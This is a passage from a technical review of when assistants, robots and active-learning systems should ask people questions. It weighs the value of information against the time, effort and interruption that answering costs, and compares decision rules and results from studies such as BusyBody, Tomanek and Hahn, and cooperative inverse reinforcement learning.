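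The first policy sent prompts at random times, four an hour unless the user changed the rate. The second sent one whenever the model put the chance of "busy" between 25% and 75%. The third sent one only if the calculated value of information exceeded the price. The fourth did the same but could also set aside old answers that no longer fitted and bring them back later, in case the user's circumstances had changed in ways the sensors missed.

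| Policy | Prompts per day | Answered "busy" | Accuracy over two weeks | Annoyance (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.4 | 73% | 66% | 7.4 |
| Uncertainty | 19.7 | 64% | 63% | 6.4 |
| Value of information | 16.2 | 63% | 71% | 6.2 |
| Value of information with forgetting | 4.7 | 47% | 70% | 4.9 |

The fourth policy achieved similar accuracy with far fewer prompts, and it sent almost none in the second week. Its users were less annoyed than the rest, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The true difference may be larger than the measured one, because Kapoor and Horvitz also sent everyone two random prompts an hour for testing, and users couldn't tell these from the policies' own prompts.

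The accuracy figures are less impressive. In the random group, the learned models were right 66% of the time, while always guessing "busy" would have been right about 73% of the time. The 66% includes mistakes from the first days, when the models had little data. Still, after two weeks and 256 prompts per person, the models in that group had not been accurate enough to justify the interruptions.

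Kapoor and Horvitz also used the same prices for everyone in this experiment. A prompt cost $2 if the user was busy and $1 if not. Treating a busy user as not busy cost $2, and the opposite mistake cost $1. Only the chance of being busy varied from person to person, so a prompt to a user with a 70% chance of being busy had an expected cost of $1.70.

A prompt that costly can be worthwhile only if its answer improves many later decisions. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to assistants that learn a user's tastes. If a question costs 0.15 and its answer improves each later task by 0.05, asking isn't worthwhile for one task, but it is for four, which gain 0.20 in total. Similarly, learning what a question costs a particular person is worthwhile for an assistant they use every day, but probably not for one they use twice. In the paper's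 system, too, the designers set the cost of asking. Each preference has a fixed cost, which the agent incurs even if the user refuses to answer.

### Workload ratings and group prices

A compromise is to estimate the cost for a group of similar people. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) does this for a robot that feeds people who cannot feed themselves. When a food is unfamiliar, the robot can try to pick it up by itself or ask the person how.

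To estimate the workload of answering a robot's questions, researchers ran an online study in which people answered them, in some conditions while adding numbers or transcribing a video. The participants were 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 people without them. After each question, participants rated its mental demand, time pressure and effort, among other things. The researchers then trained a linear model to predict this workload from the kinds of question the person had recently answered, how hard the questions were and what else the person was doing. The robot asks when the risk of choosing the wrong action exceeds the predicted workload times a scaling factor. The researchers tune this factor, which sets how much risk justifies a given workload.

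Average workload was 0.40 in the group with limitations (including the therapists) and 0.36 in the group without. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was almost 0.3. Group membership is therefore a poor predictor of any one person's workload. Still, the choice of group used to train the model had a large effect on the robot. In simulation, the robot asked about 87% of foods with the model trained on people without limitations and 33% with the model trained on the other group, and its average task success fell from 0.67 to 0.34. Each figure averages only three runs, and Banerjee and colleagues tuned the scaling factor separately for each model, so not all of the change comes from the ratings.

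They then tested a real robot with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis. That person rated the workload as low for every method, including the one in which the robot always asked. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this was because the questions were simple and the person was used to asking for help in daily life. A system that assumed questions take more effort for people with limitations would have been wrong about this person.

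### What the data can identify

Data identify a price if no other price would fit them equally well. Logged time, stated willingness to pay and observed behaviour each fail to meet this standard for a different reason.

Logged time measures how many seconds an answer takes but not what those seconds are worth to the person answering. Two people might each spend 20 seconds on the hotel question, one while waiting for a train and the other in the middle of a difficult calculation. The log also leaves out the time the second person needs to resume the calculation. It covers only questions that people answered, so if they skip the tedious ones, the average time is too low.

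Willingness to pay gives a figure in money, which the ask-or-act rule can use directly. But nobody has to pay, so a person can name a figure without much thought. A rich person may name a higher figure than a poor person for the same annoyance, which matters if a system divides its questions among several people. The figure can also change from day to day. One participant in Kapoor and Horvitz's study noticed that the prompts were more annoying at times of stress, and the program did not measure stress.

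Behaviour is attractive because it takes no extra effort from the person. A system can simply record which questions they answer, ignore or dismiss. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model a similar choice, in which a person watching a robot decides whether to take over the controls:

P(take over) = Φ(g − c)

Here g is how much better the person expects their own action to be than the robot's, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts g − c into the probability that the person takes over, which is 50% when the difference is 0 and 84% when it is 1. The person therefore takes over 84% of the time if g is 2 and c is 1, and also if g is 3 and c is 2. Someone who sees only how often the person steps in can work out g − c, but not c. Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand instead of estimating it for each person, and in simulation they chose it so that takeovers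 took up less than 30% of the time.

The same problem arises with ignored questions. A person who doesn't reply about the hotel may find the question a nuisance, or may not care which hotel they get. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that many different objectives can explain the same behaviour. Observing the person under different stakes narrows the range. Suppose they know the assistant has a 20% chance of booking the wrong hotel. They answer when a mistake would cost $40 and ignore the question when it would cost $5. Answering saves them $8 on average in the first case and $1 in the second, so their cost of answering is between $1 and $8. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) develops this idea formally. An analyst who observes the same decision-maker in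 two or more environments with different stakes can recover a set of possible costs, though not a single number.

Even this assumes that the person saw the question. If 40% of an assistant's questions get no reply, the person might be away 40% of the time and answer everything they see, or they might always be there and ignore 40% of the questions. They could also be away 25% of the time and ignore 20% of what they see, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. The questions may hardly bother them in the first case, but probably do in the second. Late replies are just as ambiguous, since one that arrives after two hours may have taken ten seconds to write once the person was back from lunch.

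BusyBody partly dealt with this problem by counting an unanswered prompt as "busy" only if the person was using the computer or talking at the time. That rules out the person being away, but they may have missed the prompt, or seen it and not thought it worth a click. A system could also measure response time from when the person opens a question rather than when it sends one, and check whether they were answering other messages in the meantime.

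### Prices in recent systems

Recent systems seldom estimate the cost for a particular person, perhaps partly because it is hard to identify. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out that the cost of an action varies with the user, and that answering questions, teaching a robot and supervising it each have their own costs. It adds that existing work models only some of these costs.

In many systems, the designer sets the cost of a person's effort. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) uses three user profiles. Teaching the robot a skill costs 50 for an experienced teacher, 100 for an average one and 200 for a novice, while answering a question about preferences costs 20 for all of them. The researchers chose these numbers with earlier studies of feedback in mind. *LHAW* (2026) instead describes the cost in words, using a line in the agent's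 instructions such as that the user is waiting for questions, or is busy with other tasks but available.

Other proposals let users set their own limits on questions. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) suggests that people could set an asking budget, postpone questions or mark situations when the assistant should not interrupt. This accommodates differences between people without estimating them, but it has the same weakness as willingness to pay, since people have to know in advance how burdensome questions will be for them.

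Some systems learn from how each person reacts but don't use the reactions to estimate a cost. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a phone assistant that records whether the user approves, changes, rejects or ignores each task it proposes, and uses the record to learn when to step in. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026), 32 people answered a survey of factual questions while a system measured their skin conductance and mouse movements to predict when they were struggling. The system adjusted its threshold for offering help to suit each person during the session. Well-timed help raised accuracy to 62%, against 41% in the comparison. However, the system predicts only when help would be useful and doesn't estimate the cost of interrupting.

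A single estimate per person may be too simple. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants can learn how people like to be helped, including when to ask, when to confirm and when to act alone. It used four simulated users based on television characters, each with 14 preferences for work and 14 for private life. In about a third of cases, the same character wanted different things in the two settings. Some preferences also changed after an assistant's action went wrong.

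The assistants had 99 sessions with each user over a simulated four months. Those that searched their records for relevant memories did no better than those with no memory. Assistants that kept notes in files did better, but they applied preferences from one setting, work or private life, to the other. Real users' preferences may be easier or harder to infer than these characters' preferences, but an estimator that averages over both settings would make the same mistake.

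A designer who doesn't know a person's exchange rate can still work out which users a policy would suit. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) reports task reward and attention cost separately for customer-service agents, using attention-cost weights that the researchers chose. Limiting the agents to between one and three questions lowered the average reward from 49.4 to 44.7 and the attention cost from 29.5 to 13.7, both on scales from 0 to 100. The limit gives up 4.7 points of reward to save 15.8 points of attention cost, or about 0.3 points of reward for each point saved. It suits anyone willing to give up more than that. To choose between the two policies, the system only needs to know whether a user's exchange rate is above or below 0.3.

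## Choosing queries by information and time

A predicted answer time matters only if it changes which question a system asks. Counting questions or clicks is a poor substitute for predicting the time. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) describes a study by Benenson and colleagues in which annotators corrected image segmentations in rounds of up to four clicks. Rounds with no clicks still took about four seconds, and rounds with four clicks were quicker than rounds with three.

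### Four rules

Let b be the expected benefit of a query, t the predicted seconds it takes, and λ the exchange rate, in units of benefit per second. There are four common ways to combine them:

- The ratio rule picks the query with the highest b / t.
- The difference rule picks the query with the highest b − λt. In seconds, the same rule is b × (1/λ) − t.
- A cap picks the query with the highest b among those with t below some maximum.
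- The rank rule sorts the queries once by benefit and once by time, gives the best query on each list the highest rank number, and picks the query with the highest α × (benefit rank) + (1 − α) × (time rank). The designer sets α between 0 and 1.

Suppose a system can ask any of three questions:

| Query | Benefit | Seconds | Benefit per second | Net value at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
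| B | 6 | 20 | 0.30 | 4.0 |
| C | 4 | 12 | 0.33 | 2.8 |

The ratio rule picks A, the difference rule picks B, and a cap of 15 seconds picks C. The rank rule picks B if α is above a half and A if it is below. It would do the same if B took 200 seconds, because ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps. The difference rule's choice depends on the exchange rate. At 0.25 per second all three queries have a net value of 1, and at higher rates A is best.

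Whether the ratio or the difference works better depends on what else the person could do with the time. If there are many queries like A, the ratio rule is right, because five of them take the same 20 seconds as B and yield 10 instead of 6. If the person will answer only one question, B is better at an exchange rate of 0.1. If the person is willing to answer all three, and no answer makes another redundant, both rules select all three, but in different orders.

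The ratio rule doesn't specify when to stop asking. Suppose the highest-ranked query left has a benefit of 0.02 and takes one second. A system that only compares ratios will ask it. The difference rule stops, because the query's net value at λ = 0.1 is −0.08. The ratio rule can stop at the same place if the designer requires b / t to exceed λ, but this is b − λt > 0 rearranged. A designer can therefore rank queries by ratio without choosing an exchange rate, but still needs one to decide when the system should stop.

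A fixed total time also ends the questioning, but the ratio rule may then use the time poorly. With 24 seconds available, the rule selects A and C, which yield 6 units of information and leave 8 seconds unused. A and B would take all 24 seconds and yield 8 units. The unused seconds matter when there are only three or four long questions to choose from, but hardly matter when there are thousands of short labels.

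### Labels and mistakes in one currency

The difference rule needs benefit and effort in the same units. In *Selective Supervision*, Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007) expressed both in a currency such as dollars. They trained a program to sort voicemail, for example by whether the caller was using a mobile phone. Labelling a message has a cost because somebody has to listen to it, and sorting a message wrongly has a cost too. The program was designed to minimise the sum of these costs.

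For a message that the program assigns to the first class with probability p, the expected cost of a mistake is

(R₁₂ + R₂₁) × p × (1 − p)

where R₁₂ is the cost of mistaking the first class for the second, and R₂₁ the cost of the opposite mistake. If either mistake costs $1, a message at 50% has an expected cost of 50 cents, and a message at 90% has one of 18 cents. The second figure looks too high, since a program that always chose the likelier class would be wrong only 10% of the time. That matters more here than in ordinary active learning, because the size of the risk, and not just the order of the messages, determines when the program stops.

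A label's benefit is the expected fall in this cost over all messages. Kapoor and colleagues define the value of information as this benefit minus the cost of the label. The program requests the label with the highest value of information and stops when no label has a positive value. Like other rules that plan one question ahead, it can stop too early.

A label is more valuable when the program will use what it learns to sort more messages, just as a question about a user's tastes is more valuable when the program will use the answer more often.

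Uneven costs change which examples the program selects. On artificial data, it chose points near the boundary between the classes when all costs were equal. When mistakes about one class cost ten times as much, it shifted towards points that probably belonged to that class. When labels for one class cost 25% more, it favoured the other class. Over 20 runs on voicemail, with at most about 20 labels, the rule had a lower average total cost than random selection or selection by uncertainty. Different dollar amounts might change how the methods rank.

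### Return on investment

Most annotation projects can't say what a point of accuracy is worth in dollars. According to Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2015), in *An Analytic and Empirical Evaluation of Return-on-Investment-Based Active Learning*, three groups responded to this in 2008 by independently proposing a ratio. Haertel's group called theirs return on investment:

(benefit − cost) / cost

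This equals benefit / cost − 1, so it ranks queries in the same order as the ratio rule. Benefit and cost don't need common units for choosing the next query, even though the formula subtracts one from the other, because multiplying every benefit by the same constant leaves the order unchanged.

The 2015 paper works out when this order is the best one. Its goal is the area under a curve of total benefit against total cost, which rewards early improvement. Take one sentence that takes 2 seconds and has a benefit of 2, and another that takes 6 seconds and has a benefit of 3. Either order ends with a benefit of 5 after 8 seconds. Starting with the quick sentence gives an area of 23, though, and starting with the slow one gives 17. Putting the steepest gains first always maximises the area if four conditions hold:

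- Benefit and cost are uncorrelated.
- Neither depends on the order of annotation.
- Given the sentences and the labels so far, one sentence's label reveals nothing about another's.
- The estimates of benefit and cost are exact, apart from a constant factor.

Real annotation violates most of these conditions. Long sentences tend to be more informative but slower to annotate, and labeling the second of two nearly identical sentences improves the model very little. Haertel and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They tested the rule by simulating part-of-speech tagging, and it still reduced total annotation cost. When the cost estimates were imperfect, the rule did better when the relationship between estimated and true benefit was closer to linear.

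For these simulations they refitted the time formula to the data from Ringger and colleagues' user study. The new formula allows 50.5 seconds per sentence, plus 2.6 per word and 4.4 per correction, where the 2008 formula had 12.6, 3.8 and 5.4. For a 25-word sentence with three wrong tags, the results are close, at about 130 seconds under the new formula and 124 under the old. They differ more for short sentences. If all the tags are right, a 25-word sentence takes 3.4 times as long as a 5-word one under the old formula and 1.8 times as long under the new one. The long sentence must be that many times as informative to be chosen under the ratio rule, so the two formulas can lead to quite different choices even though they nearly agree on the typical query.

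### Getting the benefit on the right scale

In *A Comparison of Models for Cost-Sensitive Active Learning*, Tomanek and Hahn (2010) tested the cap, the rank rule and the ratio rule on the timed MUC7 sentences. The learner again had to find names, and they averaged its F-score over 20 runs. The F-score combines the share of names the learner finds with the share of its answers that are right.

One of their measures of benefit was 1 minus the probability of the model's best sequence of labels. Ranking sentences by this score worked well, but ranking them by the score divided by time did worse than random selection. The problem is that the score can't exceed 1, so a small difference in score may represent a large difference in benefit, and dividing by time mostly selects short sentences. For example, a sentence that scores 0.90 and takes 5 seconds gets 0.18 per second, almost twice the 0.099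 of a sentence that scores 0.99 and takes 10 seconds, even though the second may offer far more benefit.

Tomanek and Hahn replaced the score u with e^(20u). In the example, this gives the second sentence about six times the benefit of the first for twice the time, so the ratio rule picks it. With this correction, the ratio rule did better than active learning that ignored time. They chose 20 because it gave the score a correlation of 0.90 with another measure of uncertainty, instead of 0.65. That measure is also only a stand-in for benefit, so nobody has checked the formula against what the model learned from each sentence.

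They suggest that the same mistake may explain why Settles and colleagues often saw no gain from dividing uncertainty by time. The tendency of uncertainty and time to rise together may also have contributed.

The other two rules had settings that were hard to choose:

| Rule | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | 7.5 seconds | F-score never passes 0.84 |
| Cap | 10 seconds | F-score never passes 0.86 |
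| Cap | 15 seconds | Same as ignoring time |
| Ranks | α = 0.5 | Falls to the level of random selection |
| Ranks | α = 0.75 | Larger early gains, later worse than ignoring time |
| Ranks | α = 0.9 | Never worse than ignoring time in the range shown |

Useful sentences run out if the cap is too strict, but a loose cap excludes almost nothing. The rank rule, using the uncorrected score to measure benefit, did better than the cap and the corrected ratio, which were about equal. With a different measure of uncertainty, no rule was clearly best. Tomanek and Hahn still slightly prefer the ratio for real projects because a new project has no data for tuning a cap or α, but the ratio needs a correction curve, which also requires data.

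Their main result, a saving of up to 54% of true annotation time, depended on both how sentences were selected and how they were labelled. The learner chose sentences by the corrected ratio, the annotator labelled only the words the model was unsure about, and the model labelled the rest. This reached an F-score of 0.85 in 2,806 seconds, against more than 6,060 for random selection. When the annotator labelled whole sentences, the ratio rule alone cut the time to 3,410 seconds, a saving of 44%.

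These figures probably overstate the gains for two reasons. The learner was given the true labeling time for every sentence before choosing, whereas a real system would have to predict it. And a person who labels three doubtful words in a long sentence still has to read some of the rest, which the recorded times may not fully reflect. But the gains would last longer with a larger pool. This one had only about 2,800 sentences, and all three rules beat time-blind selection only in the first 2,500 to 4,000 seconds, after which sentences that were both quick to label and informative became scarce.

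### Labelling, selecting or ranking

A learner can choose the kind of question as well as the example. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, used three kinds of query to teach a program to tell positive words from negative ones. The annotator could label a single word, select the most positive (or most negative) word from a list and label it, or rank the whole list and mark where the positive words end.

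A label has two possible answers, so it provides at most 1 bit. Selecting from n words has 2n possible answers, and ranking them has (n + 1)!. For four words, selecting provides at most 3 bits and ranking at most 6.9 bits. Ranking always provides more information than selecting from the same list, but it also takes longer, so the researchers measured how much longer.

They recruited 101 people online and asked each to answer 20 selection and 20 ranking queries, with half of them starting on each type. After removing those who failed attention checks, they had usable answers from 83 people for selection and 63 for ranking. The fitted times in seconds for a list of n words were:

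selection: 4.01 + 0.63n

ranking: −0.32 + 4.41n

Each extra word in the list adds 0.63 seconds to a selection and 4.41 seconds to a ranking. The formulas fit the average times closely but predict individual times poorly, explaining 11% of the variation for selection and 37% for ranking. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also checked whether queries took longer to answer as the learner reached harder words. They compared queries from the first five rounds, around round 200 and around round 1,000, and found no difference in answer time after accounting for the length of the list. This result is reassuring because active learning on the MUC7 articles did pick slower words.

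The learning itself was a simulation. For each word, the program drew an answer from the spread of scores in an existing sentiment dataset. The paper gives the average number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy and the expected time for each. It doesn't multiply them, but the products are easy to work out:

| Query | Queries to 75% accuracy | Seconds per query | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
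| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.37 | 5,725 |
| Select from four words | 468 | 6.53 | 3,056 |
| Rank four words | 191 | 17.32 | 3,308 |

Ranking needs 59% fewer questions than selection but takes about 8% more time, so the better choice depends on whether questions or time are counted. The time difference is small enough to be due to chance, since the question counts are averages over ten runs and the paper's text gives slightly different ones (about 500 selections and 196 rankings).

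By the paper's estimates, ranking gives more information per unit of expected time than selection at every list length. The rate for selection peaks at three words, while the rate for ranking keeps rising up to ten, the longest list the researchers considered feasible. Ranking's higher estimated rate conflicts with the table for lists of four. One possible reason is that the estimates depend on a model of how people answer, while the simulated answers came from actual human scores. Another is that equal gains in information about the classifier may not produce equal gains in accuracy.

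Martín-Urcelay and colleagues report that choosing queries by information rate reduced learning time by more than 57% compared with active learning that only asks for labels. Their table shows savings of 47% for selecting from four words and 42% for ranking four, so the 57% presumably comes from ranking ten. Participants ranked lists of two to eight words, so the time for ten is an extrapolation. The straight-line fit gives 43.8 seconds. A curve that rises with the square of the list length fits almost as well, explaining 36% of the variation, and gives 51.7 seconds. If the curve is right and the 57% does come from ten-word rankings, the saving is closer to 49%.

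The estimate of 4.37 seconds for a single label is a bigger worry. It also looks like an extrapolation, because the participants answered only selection and ranking queries, and the figure is the average of what the two formulas give for a list of one word. If a label took 2.3 seconds, 1,310 labels would take as long as 468 selections. That seems plausible, since one of the MUC7 students averaged 1.37 seconds per phrase in one block, though on a different task.

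The paper shows that the best query depends on response times. With another set of assumed times, which a different interface might produce, the best query changes from ranking ten words to selecting from two. A designer who wants to use this method should time every query type, including plain labels, in the interface that annotators will use.

### Interrupting the reader

Another way to save time is to make the query shorter. Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic (2013), in *Towards Anytime Active Learning*, let the learner show only the first k words of a document and ask for a label on that basis. The learner picks the document and the number of words with the highest

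VoI − λ × k

where VoI is the expected fall in the classifier's error. At λ = 0.0001, a request to read 100 words has to lower the error by at least one percentage point. Because gains shrink as the classifier improves, Ramirez-Loaiza and colleagues also set λ to a fixed fraction of the current error, so that reading becomes cheaper as training goes on. That keeps the learner asking, but it reflects the designer's wish for further improvement. The hundredth document is no less tiring to read than the first.

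In one simulation, showing ten words per document reached the same accuracy after 5,000 words as showing full documents did after 25,000. Counting words exaggerates the time saved, because readers also need a few seconds to get started on each document. The same three researchers measured this a year later in *Anytime Active Learning* (Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic, 2014). Five people judged whether film reviews were positive, and three judged whether online posts were about aviation or cars. All of them could answer "I don't know". In the table, the time per usable label is the average time divided by the share of documents that received a label.

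| Words shown | Reviews: seconds | Reviews: "don't know" | Reviews: seconds per usable label | Posts: seconds | Posts: "don't know" | Posts: seconds per usable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 53% | 12.1 | 5.2 | 50% | 10.4 |
| 25 | 8.2 | 33% | 12.2 | 6.5 | 38% | 10.5 |
| 50 | 10.9 | 24% | 14.3 | 7.6 | 42% | 13.1 |
| 75 | 15.9 | 12% | 18.1 | 9.1 | 22% | 11.7 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 13% | 19.2 | 10.3 | 13% | 11.8 |

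For reviews, labeling from 100 words took about three times as long as labeling from 10. Showing 25 words still gave a usable label in about two thirds of the time needed for 100. The gain was much smaller for posts.

Ramirez-Loaiza and colleagues then simulated annotators with these average times and similar rates of "don't know". After an hour of simulated work on reviews, the classifier scored 0.792 with 25 words shown and 0.752 with 100, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The paper reports this as 17% less error, where error means the distance from a perfect score, not the share of reviews misclassified. The best length for posts was 50 words, even though that length had the worst time per usable label in the user study. The study had only three people, so the high rate of "don't know" at 50 words may be a fluke.

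The best length differed between the two tasks, so they also let the learner choose it for each document, using the ratio

uncertainty × chance of getting a label / time

All three terms are necessary. Without the uncertainty term, the learner kept choosing posts with certain car-related words in the subject line, because annotators nearly always labeled them. It got "don't know" only 2% of the time but soon stopped learning. With all three terms, it beat the best fixed length on reviews and matched it on posts. The simulated annotators never gave a wrong label, but a real person who sees only 25 words of a review could be misled if it opens with praise and then turns hostile.

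A learner can also leave the document whole and expect people to skim. Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya (2026), in *CAL-Log*, use the ratio rule with a predicted time of

α + β × log(1 + words)

With α at zero, a 500-word document takes about 1.6 times as long as a 50-word one. The paper cites Ringger and colleagues' user study for this figure, but the 2008 formula from that study gives a ratio of about 9. People in the study had to check a tag on every word, so they couldn't skim. How time grows with length depends on the task, and logarithmic growth is more plausible for judging a news story's topic than for checking its grammar.

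Their main tests don't settle the question, because the simulated annotators read every word at a constant speed and slowed down as they tired. Across ten datasets, the logarithmic version had a slightly better average score over the whole budget than a version with time proportional to length (0.610 against 0.599). The proportional version reached the target accuracy sooner, in 32 minutes on average against 38. Methods that ignored time took between 94 and 149 minutes, so taking length into account mattered much more than the choice between the two versions.

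### Tests with real annotators

Nearly all the savings above come from simulations, even where the times came from real people. Cost-CAUSE is an exception because, after simulation, it was also tested with people who annotated while the learner chose their sentences. In *Cost-aware active learning for named entity recognition in clinical text*, Denny, Cohen and colleagues (2019) predicted annotation time from the words and grammar of each sentence in medical records, and added the prediction to CAUSE, an existing active learning method.

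This second step can change the conclusion. *Active Learning for Named Entity Recognition in Clinical Text*, a dissertation that tested the earlier method, reports that active learning saved about 33% of the annotation cost in simulation. With real users, the largest saving was about 26.5% of the time, for one person. Real annotators get tired, make mistakes and speed up with practice, so a small user study can't measure precisely how much a method saves.

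A user test of CAUSE had two nurses annotate sentences that the method chose and random sentences. This tested whether active learning helps, but not whether predicting annotation time does. Testing that would require the same people to use both CAUSE and Cost-CAUSE, in varying order so that practice doesn't favour either one.

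## Assistance games with a cost for communication

In active learning, the annotator only answers questions. A person with an assistant can also volunteer information, correct a mistake or do part of the work themselves. An assistance game includes these actions because the person is also a player.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game for a human and a robot. It consists of:

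- the possible states of the world
- the actions open to each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- the possible values of θ, which describes what the person wants
- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ
- the probabilities of each starting state and each θ
- a discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count

The person knows θ from the start and the robot doesn't. At each step, both players see the state, choose an action, see what the other did and earn the same reward. The robot can share the person's reward without taking on their tastes. If it learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it should make coffee for them, not want to drink coffee.

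The game has no separate reward for asking, teaching or learning. These are worth doing only if they lead to more reward later.

### How much the person says

The original game has no explicit penalty for communication, but communicating can still reduce reward. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, in any mix. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

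Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot at first treats all values as equally likely and assumes that the person works as if they were alone. If the person makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, the robot concludes that θ is above 0.5 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 on their own work to send a message that raises the value of the robot's work by 3.2. At θ = 0.9 the same message would lose reward, because 90 paperclips are then worth 81 and 50 of each are still worth 50.

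Some messages take the person no extra effort. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the first shape needs a block at the side, while for the second shape the side and the top are equally good. Suppose the robot starts with a 25% estimate that the person wants the first shape, and the person puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person is thinking only about building raises its estimate to 40%, so it still builds the second shape. A robot that treats the person's moves as possible signals infers that someone who wanted the second shape would have used the top to make that clear, so it builds the first.

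The second robot relies on the person to send signals. If people choose at random whenever two moves are equally good, it builds the wrong shape 37.5% of the time in this example, compared with 25% for the first robot. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves more generally that, in games with a shared reward, a robot that takes actions at face value does better with a person who teaches than a robot that expects teaching does with a person who doesn't teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that a robot that looks for signals gives people more control over what it does, which is true for people who know how to signal to it.

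### Effort as a shared loss

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turn the game into a conversation. The state includes everything the two players have said, and their actions include messages. The shared reward is

R = G − C

where G is the worth of the final result, given what the user wants, and C is the communication cost. G comes only at the end of the conversation, while every message can add to C.

The assistant therefore counts the user's effort as its own loss when it decides whether to ask. The user faces the same trade-off when deciding how much to write. Suppose the effort of writing a second sentence counts as a loss of 0.05, and the sentence raises the chance of the right result from 80% to 90%. The second sentence is worth writing if the right result is worth 1, but not if the right result is worth 0.4.

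Finding the best strategies for both players is hard because each depends on the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the problem reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single planner acts without seeing the full state. They also show that the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ, not the whole history. But their solution assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies beforehand, which a user and an assistant rarely do.

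A more practical approach is to fix a model of how the user behaves, which makes the user part of the assistant's environment. The user's goal is the hidden part of the state, and their messages are evidence about it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) takes this approach to train an assistant that helps with building, using a user model trained by imitation. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly because the reward was noisy, since it also depended on the user's actions. Early in training, the clearest feedback the assistant got was that its own attempts to build tended to be wrong. *AssistanceZero* instead learns to predict the goal and the user's actions, and uses these predictions to plan ahead.

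When the user model is fixed, the solution is only as good as that model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues model a user who replies to every question, so only the assistant still weighs whether a message is worth the effort.

### Earlier ways to charge for a question

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, studies an agent that earns a reward for each action but sees that reward only if it pays a fee c. In a clinical trial, for example, finding out how a patient responded may take an expensive test. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, seen and unseen, minus its total fees. The model represents the person who provides the rewards only through the fee, so that person makes no choices.

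Suppose the agent chooses among the same few options in every round, doesn't know their average rewards, and incurs a cost each time it asks. The best plan is to ask for a while and then never again. The agent learns nothing in a round when it doesn't ask, and it then has fewer rounds left in which to use new information, so if asking isn't worth the cost now, it won't be later.

The hard part is deciding when to stop. If option A has succeeded in 7 of 10 observed tries and option B in 5 of 10, one more observation can't change which looks better. An agent that considers one observation at a time gives it a value of zero and stops, even if B could easily be the better option and thousands of rounds remain. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate m, the number of observations in a row that it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best. Their agent pays if

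c × m < α × (expected loss from committing to the best-looking option now)

where α is a setting that makes the agent more or less willing to pay. If m is 8 and the fee is 2, for example, the agent compares a total of 16 with the loss it expects over all the remaining rounds.

The experiments tested fees of 2 and 50 over 10,000 rounds, with a reward of 0 or 1 in each round. Even a fee of 50 can be worthwhile, because always choosing an option that succeeds 20 percentage points less often than the best one loses 2,000 in reward over the whole run. The rule did not quite beat the best alternative at either fee, but it was more reliable across the two.

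In tasks with several steps, some situations come up whatever the agent does, such as the opening position in chess. Information about the reward in those situations can't change any decision, so the agent should never request it. In one such task with a high fee for reward information, an agent that never requested any did remarkably well.

Krueger and colleagues chose all of these fees themselves, though they suggest that a person could set the fee to suit the situation. Schulze and Evans (2018) build on this work in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* and justify the fee on the grounds that providing rewards takes human labour.

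A system may also have to choose between asking a question and doing other work. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues give the example of a robot that is making a pie and doesn't know which filling the person wants. While the person is busy, the robot can make the dough, which is the same for every filling, and find out which one they want afterwards.

Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamworks*, model an agent that helps a teammate it has never worked with, as a hospital robot might when it fetches tools for a doctor. When the agent asks about the teammate's goal, it gives up a move to ask and the teammate gives up a move to answer. The cost of a query can also vary with its complexity. These costs are assumptions of the model, not measurements of how much a question bothers a doctor.

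Instead of asking, the agent can watch its teammate. Macke and colleagues calculate the expected number of steps before the teammate does something that rules out one of two possible goals. In one example on a grid, this takes five steps at worst but only two or three on average, depending on the goal. The agent's own best moves are the same for both goals until step 4. A rule based on the worst case would consider asking at steps 4 and 5, but by then the agent will probably know the goal. If its best moves were the same until step 7, it would have no reason to ask.

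### Asking first or correcting later

In the hotel example, most questions were unnecessary because a correction took little effort. To see how little effort a correction must take for this to hold, suppose the assistant assigns a 70% probability to one meaning of a request and 30% to another. The right result is worth 1. Asking a question subtracts 0.2 and always gets a correct answer.

If the action is final, asking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and acting is worth 0.7, so the assistant should ask.

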